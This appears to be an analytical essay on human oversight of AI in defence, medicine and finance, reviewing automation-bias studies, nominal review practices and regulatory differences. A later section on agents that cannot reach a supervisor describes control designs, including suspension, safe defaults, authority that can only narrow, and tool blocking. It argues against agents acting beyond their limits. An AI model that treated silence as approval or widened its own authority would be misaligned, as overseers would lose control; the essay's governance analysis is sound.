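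Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin addressed this by looking at whether the advice was right. In May 2025 they gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9%. Many of those rounds had correct advice, which lowered both rates. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

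Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would make distrust of AI a far bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is doubtful because the paper's total of 516 rounds seems to include those in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds included AI advice, which makes roughly 520 easier rounds with advice.

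The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging and may be due to training, but they also took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. They were not yet officers, and none of them was tired or under fire during the test.

### Recruiters and lenders

The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's research centre. They asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to each choose 12 times between two applicants to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

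One group worked without AI. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI they favoured neither sex, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men. The fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality.

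The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Their overrides partly reflected their own preferences and did not filter out the AI's discrimination.

Colleagues, policies and the threat of lawsuits restrain real recruiters and lenders, so the size of these effects may differ in practice. But warning people about discrimination was not enough to make them resist it. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to disregard an output therefore does little for a rejected applicant unless someone also tests the system and monitors its results.

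### Doctors using language models

Doctors have also struggled to benefit from a model that is better than they are. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

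The model was GPT-4, which is several generations old. Later trials are somewhat more favourable to doctors working with AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance when patient information arrived in stages. It also cites work suggesting that doctors gain more with training in AI. The study itself tested an assistant that made suggestions while the doctor was talking to the patient. It too found a sign that doctors relied on the AI too much.

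In a trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. That claim is too strong, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the doctors. The comparison also does not show what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

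Written cases also make the models look better than they are, because someone has already collected the relevant facts. In a clinic, the doctor has to notice that a patient is short of breath or has left something out. Requiring a doctor to approve a model's diagnosis could lower accuracy on written cases and still be sensible for patients seen in person.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The evidence from breast screening in Sweden is much more encouraging. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the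 radiologists to check.

In a breast cancer trial, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. The trial's main measure was the rate of cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. It did so narrowly, since the data were compatible with an increase of up to 18%. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

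In this trial, AI was used to select which mammograms got a second reader, and at least one radiologist still examined every image rather than just approving the AI's verdict. This is a good way to use scarce specialists. But the trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added to the AI.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers can check a system only while they can still do the work themselves. The first direct evidence on whether AI erodes that ability comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and AI can point out possible ones on the screen. Doctors usually find more with this help. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found an adenoma in 36.7% of examinations without AI and 44.7% with it.

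Zhou's article reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so even experienced doctors may lose skill.

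However, this was an observational study, and the patients in the two periods differed. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

Later research has not confirmed the loss of skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss. A US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies found that AI raised detection among doctors of all skill levels (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). But that result applies to doctors using AI, so it does not show how well they would work without it. Until longer studies settle the question, hospitals could have doctors do some examinations without AI and track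 their results.

### Review in name only

The people in these experiments were trying to review, but in practice an organisation may leave its reviewers no time to do so. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software had picked out the claims for refusal. Cigna disputed the account and said the process helped it pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive tests. If the figure is right, the doctors could not have opened the patients' files. They would therefore have caught almost no errors, but their signatures would still have satisfied a rule that only a doctor may refuse a claim.

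In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that during the war in Gaza officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a target, mostly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

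Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds to review each target were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by the Washington Post and put more weight on how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. More review time would help if officers had only 20 seconds. But if commanders had already decided to accept weak evidence, a careful officer following their rules would have approved the same targets however long the review took.

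During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, even though crews were supposed to supervise the weapons. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for recognising friendly aircraft, and partly to an established organisational practice of trusting the automated settings by default.

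A crew can also make a fatal mistake by distrusting a machine. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that information under extreme stress. Telling crews to be more sceptical of machines might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would have been bad advice for the crew of the Vincennes.

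More warnings won't necessarily help either, as Citigroup's trader showed by clicking past hundreds of them.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that oversight rules can be harmful as well as ineffective. Green examined 41 laws, policies and other official documents. Some restricted decisions made entirely by software, some stressed human discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people could provide the protection these documents promised. For example, London police officers using live face recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

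The first harm is a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a program it doesn't trust on the grounds that a person will check the results. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a program's score for the risk of reoffending when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a sentence is useless. If the score does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was accurate enough to use.

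The second harm is that blame moves from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. In Detroit, for example, police arrested the wrong man after a false face recognition match. The police chief blamed careless investigators, although he had said the technology was wrong 96% of the time. Green would instead require agencies to justify a program before using it, with experiments showing that their staff can oversee it. They would then have to publish the justification and get approval from the public or an elected body.

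One reply is that many laws already require both testing and oversight. The Pentagon tests autonomous weapons and trains their operators, and the AI Act sets standards for accuracy and human oversight. Green's warning about false security applies more strongly where human review replaces testing, as under the FDA's exemption for decision support.

Another reply is that people should make some decisions even if they sometimes get them wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy. Ramos gave permission to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI might have prevented the mistake by flagging contradictions, but still believes a person should decide whether to kill in close combat, where so much depends on reading people's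 intentions.

The story is weak evidence that people judge better than machines, since several trained observers agreed and were all wrong. It is better evidence for keeping a person in charge for the sake of accountability. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, which no machine could have done. But this doesn't show that the person in charge will catch errors, so a government that also wants errors caught has to arrange for that separately.

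Much of the research since 2021 supports Green. In the European experiment, recruiters and lenders failed in the way Green predicted, and the 2026 analysis of generative AI found that people working with AI still tend to do worse than the better of the two would alone. But the Swedish trial shows that people and AI can work well together if the system directs people's attention instead of presenting a finished answer for approval.

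### Ways to improve review

Reviewers can make a preliminary decision before they see the system's answer. Green is sceptical of oversight in general but cites experiments in which this improved the joint decisions of reviewer and system. This approach takes longer because the reviewer has to do the whole task, and it would be pointless if the reviewer then changed every answer to match the system's.

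Another approach is to divide the work so that the person and the AI each do the parts they are better at. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments that did this, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. This is only a correlation, since those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

A system can also send reviewers only the cases it is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the loan program that errs 2% of the time flags 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions as doubtful, and those include 150 of its 200 errors. If the reviewer checks only the flagged cases, with the same skill as before, 60 of their errors remain and the reviewer adds about 26 new ones. Including the 50 errors in the unflagged cases, the total is about 136, or 1.4%, compared with 374 if the reviewer had checked everything. But this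 works only if the program can identify which decisions are doubtful, and it doesn't help the 50 people whose cases the program got wrong but did not flag.

Explanations are a less reliable remedy, although many rules depend on them. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. Their 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. In some experiments that Green cites, however, explanations made people trust wrong advice more. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer may be worse than no explanation, so organisations need to test how their own reviewers respond to such explanations.

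Training helped in some earlier studies but did not eliminate automation bias. The professionals in the European experiment wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on how their decisions turned out. Some agencies require staff to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval before overriding a program. This should reduce careless overrides, but it could also discourage justified ones, since accepting the program's answer requires no paperwork.

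An organisation that tests its reviewers by planting known mistakes also needs to include cases the system got right. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get top marks.

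## Where the three domains agree and differ

Human reviewers catch errors too inconsistently for any of the three domains to rely on them alone, so each also uses testing, limits and ways to stop the system. A comparison of the domains needs separate finance columns for trading and consumer credit, because the rules for each protect different people.

| | Defence (US) | Medicine | Trading | Consumer credit |
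|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds authority | Commanders, using weapons that officials have approved | Licensed clinicians, with the patient's consent | The trading firm, and the broker over access to the exchange | The lender |
| What the system may do alone | Select and attack targets within its approved use | Carry out its authorised function, such as adjusting insulin | Choose and send orders within set limits | Decide applications, in the EU only under an exception |
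| When a person must judge | Before development, before fielding and at activation | Before sale and at prescription, and for most software at each recommendation | In the EU, at sign-off, during monitoring and before releasing a blocked order | In the EU and Britain, when the applicant contests the result; in the US, when reviewing the model |
| What the person must see | The weapon's status, and which actions it leaves to the operator | The basis of each recommendation (exempt decision support), or instructions and alarms (devices) | Completed trades and alerts | In the EU and Britain, the relevant data and the applicant's side |
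| How the system stops | An operator ends the attack, or the weapon breaks off by itself | The patient or clinician turns it off, or it falls back to a preset dose | Automatic blocks, kill functionality or a circuit breaker | A reviewer changes the decision, or the lender withdraws the model |
| Who can contest the result | Nobody harmed has a right to a review under the directive | The patient, in court or before a licensing board | The parties can ask the exchange to cancel an obvious error, but trades generally stand | The applicant in the EU and Britain; in the US, applicants can dispute the data |
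| Who pays for harm | Usually the victims, since US law bars most claims over combat | The clinician or maker, if the patient proves negligence or a defect | The trading firm first | The applicant, unless the lender or credit agency broke the law |

In all three domains, people or firms keep authority and the system can act only within limits, normally after testing. A substantial change usually triggers another review, and somebody can usually stop the system. But in Utah, the doctor whose name goes on a renewed prescription may know nothing about the patient, and the Pentagon directive allows a weapon that nobody can reach after launch, provided it stays within its limits or stops.

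The rules differ most in how they treat the person harmed. If a bank's software refuses a woman in Munich a car loan, she can ask for a person to review the decision. An injured patient can sue the doctor or complain to a licensing board. Directive 3000.09 has no procedure for the family of someone killed by mistake. Congress can demand an explanation of the strike, but the family cannot force Congress to demand one.

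Medicine is the strictest of the three domains about who may decide. A doctor generally may not hand prescribing over to software, even software that the FDA has authorised. Some finance staff are also registered, but a registered trader may leave placing orders entirely to software.

Trading relies most heavily on hard limits. They work well there because a firm can cap the money at risk, and losing money is the main harm it wants to avoid. A weapon can also be confined to an area, such as a ten-kilometre square, but confining it does not establish how many civilians are inside that area.

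### Why the rules differ

Naval guns fire and market makers quote prices too quickly for a person to approve each burst or price. But time pressure does not explain the approach to nuclear weapons, since the United States and China have agreed that humans should keep the decision to use them even though a president may have only minutes to respond to an attack.

Whether an act can be undone only partly explains whether a person must approve it first. In credit, European rules often leave human review until after a refusal, when the lender can still grant the loan. But even though nobody can reverse a death, the directive lets the drone that hunts for tanks attack without approval for each target after senior review.

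Money can compensate for most trading losses, which helps to explain why regulators allow so much automation in markets. But EU law gave the customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case a right to an explanation of the automated assessment, even though only a €10-a-month phone contract was at stake.

An active adversary makes human supervision harder. Enemies jam radio links and set out decoys, so commanders want weapons that keep working without a supervisor. They also have good reason not to publish when a weapon will stop. Traders also face rivals who look for predictable algorithms to exploit and manipulators who place false orders, but regulators still insist on fixed limits and kill functionality.

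The directive gives the families of victims of the Minab school strike no right to a review, even though the strike is public knowledge. Secrecy might explain why victims of a strike cannot examine the evidence themselves, but an inspector with a security clearance could examine it, much as a court or data protection authority can examine a secret credit scoring method.

The last common explanation for the differences is who bears the risk. If it is right, rules should be lighter where the user of a system pays for its mistakes, as Knight Capital did, and stricter where someone else suffers, as patients do when an insurer refuses care. Defence is the clearest exception, because civilians near a target bear much of the risk but have the fewest rights, and usually have no vote in the country that attacks them.

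A historical explanation fits more of the table than any of these. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that in health, finance and legal practice, the sector "already governed the decision before the decision was automated". Doctors needed licences and armies had chains of command long before either used software. However, history does not explain Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right over decisions made by software that it does not give them over decisions made by a loan officer.

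### What the person is there to do

The phrase "human in the loop" hides a further difference, because lawmakers want people there for different reasons. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine roles:

| Role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors or bias, or adapts a result to the circumstances | A bank reviewer who spots a stranger's unpaid bill |
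| Resilience | Takes over or shuts the system down when it fails | Trading staff who use kill functionality |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons that make a decision more acceptable | A loan officer who explains a refusal |
| Dignitary | Ensures that people are more than data to the system | A reviewer who hears an applicant's side |
| Accountability | Answers for the result | A captain who switches on a Phalanx gun |
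| Stand-in | Shows that someone has done something about the risk | A clerk who can only click "approve" |
| Friction | Slows the system down | A risk manager who must check a blocked order before its release |
| Warm body | Keeps a job | A fighter pilot who resists replacement by drones |
| Interface | Helps people deal with the system | A doctor who explains an eye test result |

The abilities a human reviewer needs depend on the reviewer's role. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the outcome. One who justifies a decision must understand it but need not be able to change it. A person who is there only to absorb blame, a "liability sponge", need not understand the decision or be able to change it.

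Michigan's MIDAS program, which looked for fraud in unemployment claims, shows what human correction can and cannot achieve. According to Crootof and colleagues, it sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often did not check, accused those it had flagged, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not respond. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so review may not account for the whole difference. The state later agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. That makes someone answerable for each accusation, but the 44% error rate suggests that the state also needed a better program.

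A person can also be held accountable for a system they cannot properly control. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. Its captain had put an unreliable navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer steering between stations by accident. The indicator showing which station was steering was too small for the helmsmen to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, though he pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. It also committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. The system's design had made it very difficult for the captain to fill the corrective role, although he still filled the accountability role.

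Dignity matters much more in some settings than in others. Crootof and colleagues note that an incoming missile has no claim to a human decision about whether to shoot it down. The same distinction helps explain why the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people but only restrict many that target objects.

Dignity can also conflict with accuracy. Even if a program predicted reoffending better than judges do, Crootof and colleagues think there could be good reasons to keep judges central to sentencing. A legislature might reasonably accept some extra errors to protect dignity, but it should then stop defending the judge's role as a way to reduce errors.

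They recommend that lawmakers state which role the human is meant to play, or require designers to do so, with lighter scrutiny for well-supported answers and fines for evasion. Few companies would admit that a person is there to take the blame, but a stated role would give inspectors something to test. Companies benefit from a vague label because inspectors can't test it. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that when a regulation excludes systems in which a human plays a part, it creates an incentive to claim a "human in the loop" without explaining what that human does.

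### When no supervisor answers

None of these roles helps if the person is absent. For example, an AI agent may encounter a situation outside its approved limits and request instructions when nobody can answer in time.

Engineers have proposed several designs for what an agent does while it waits for a reply. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent that refers a decision to someone else stays suspended until it gets a response. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) sets a deadline, after which the agent follows a safe default from the organisation's policy. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent can ask a short question and use a preset answer if nobody replies. Its example is a customer with two orders who mentions cancelling only one.

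Waiting is usually harmless for a loan application. It can be much worse in the other settings.

In defence, an agent might be flying a tank-hunting drone when jamming cuts the link to its operator. The only tanks it can find are just outside its permitted area. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, the drone must break off the attack because it cannot reach its operator, even though the tanks may later kill soldiers. The directive does not specify where the drone should go next. The drone's designers must decide that, because an armed drone that runs out of fuel over a village is still dangerous.

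The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not start choosing their own targets if communications failed. The 2023 text omits this rule, but its definitions probably have much the same effect, because a weapon designed to choose new targets after losing its link counts as autonomous and would normally need senior review.

In medicine, the agent might control an insulin pump for a patient who falls ill overnight. Her glucose readings move outside the range in which the maker tested the software, she sleeps through the alarm, and the clinic does not answer the phone. Stopping all insulin would be dangerous because someone with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without it. Existing pumps restrict the software instead of switching everything off. According to Innolitics, the Omnipod 5 returns from its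 limited mode to full automation once it receives a valid glucose reading, so nobody has to approve the change.

The preset dose is a fallback for missing data, but this patient's readings are accurate. If her blood sugar is falling, even that dose could be too much. The maker therefore has to choose a suitable response before the pump goes on sale, which might include pausing insulin or alerting a relative. The agent may not prescribe a new drug, however confident it is, because no one has given it the legal power.

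In finance, a trading agent might try to buy futures to offset its losses in a falling market. The firm's controls block the order because it would exceed the agent's position limit. Neither the trader nor the risk manager answers, so under the EU rules the order stays blocked because nobody is there to release it. The firm may lose money that the trade would have saved. The agent can still cancel its waiting orders or reduce its positions, if its limits allow.

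In each case, an agent that gets no answer gains no new permission, so its default action must stay within the permissions it already has. Letting an agent attack or buy outside its limits by default would mean treating silence as approval. The customer service agent could safely default to cancelling the one order the customer mentioned, if it already had permission to cancel orders.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a system for registering agents that includes this principle. People would write their judgement in advance, as legal terms that a computer can check before each action. A supervising program could narrow an agent's authority but never widen it. If a group of agents referred decisions faster than the responsible person could review them, the system would narrow the group's authority or stop it from creating more agents. Blycha and colleagues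 acknowledge that narrowing authority can also cause harm, for example by making a company break a contract, so the terms would have to limit the narrowing too. They have yet to measure how well the system works.

Written limits also need enforcement. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that instructions set before delegation are only statements of intent unless some mechanism can make the agent respond to them. The mechanism might block the agent's access to certain tools or return control to a person when the agent becomes too uncertain. After an accident, investigators should therefore ask who chose and tested the fallback, as well as who missed the request to take over.

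### One standard or several?

One argument for a common standard is that people have similar weaknesses in every sector. Radiologists and military cadets have both followed wrong advice from a machine. *Humanwashing* finds that problems identified in lethal AI also appear in healthcare, finance, vehicles and aviation. The definition of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* could apply to all of these sectors, because it judges oversight by whether it reduces harm, including harm that human intervention might cause.

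A common rule can also fill gaps in sector-specific rules. Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* notes that the EU's Medical Device Regulation does not itself require human oversight. The European Commission's proposal to take most AI devices out of the AI Act therefore left it unclear whether they would still be subject to such a requirement.

The main argument against a common standard is that it cannot contain useful numbers. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) notes that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that helps diagnose disease. Rules for one sector can be much more specific. Crootof and colleagues cite US railway rules that require designers of certain train control systems to keep the operator "in the loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time, a figure that would make no sense for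 a naval gun.

A general rule may also mix several purposes. Crootof and colleagues found that the 2021 draft of the AI Act used product-safety methods to protect fundamental rights, including dignity. Product testing can show how many errors a reviewer catches, but not whether a rejected applicant received a fair hearing.

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes linking the form of oversight to each sector's requirements, partly because costs, political systems and competing interests might otherwise determine how much oversight there is. This seems optimistic, since sectors have their own interests. The Pentagon writes the rules for its own weapons, and doctors have an interest in protecting their jobs. Countries also regulate the same sector differently. According to *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the Bank of Thailand requires human participation or oversight whenever AI is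 used to approve credit, new accounts or transfers. British law lets software refuse most loans without human involvement, as long as applicants can challenge the result.

The three domains may find it hard to agree even on vocabulary. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command" for military robots, because close control conflicts with the freedom that commanders give their subordinates. Armies have long experience of commanding subordinates who are out of contact, but they cannot court-martial a drone, so the word "command" could make a weapon seem more accountable than it is.

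A layered standard is the most convincing compromise. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* proposes common standards for methods and evidence, which each sector would refine. The common layer could require an organisation to state what its reviewers are for, what the system does if nobody answers, and how it has tested both. Each sector would set its own limits, such as the largest order a program may send or the number of X-rays a radiologist may check in an hour. Regulators could then learn from one another's tests without applying the same thresholds in every sector.

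This would leave some of the largest differences in place. The AI Act exempts military systems, and governments have not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. A standard for oversight would also not settle who pays for harm. In February 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to deal with evidence about AI in court. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that no successor is planned. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contract terms limiting liability can distance the companies that create AI products from the harm they cause and make victims less likely to recover damages. A patient harmed by a hospital's software could therefore receive no compensation even if the hospital met every oversight requirement.
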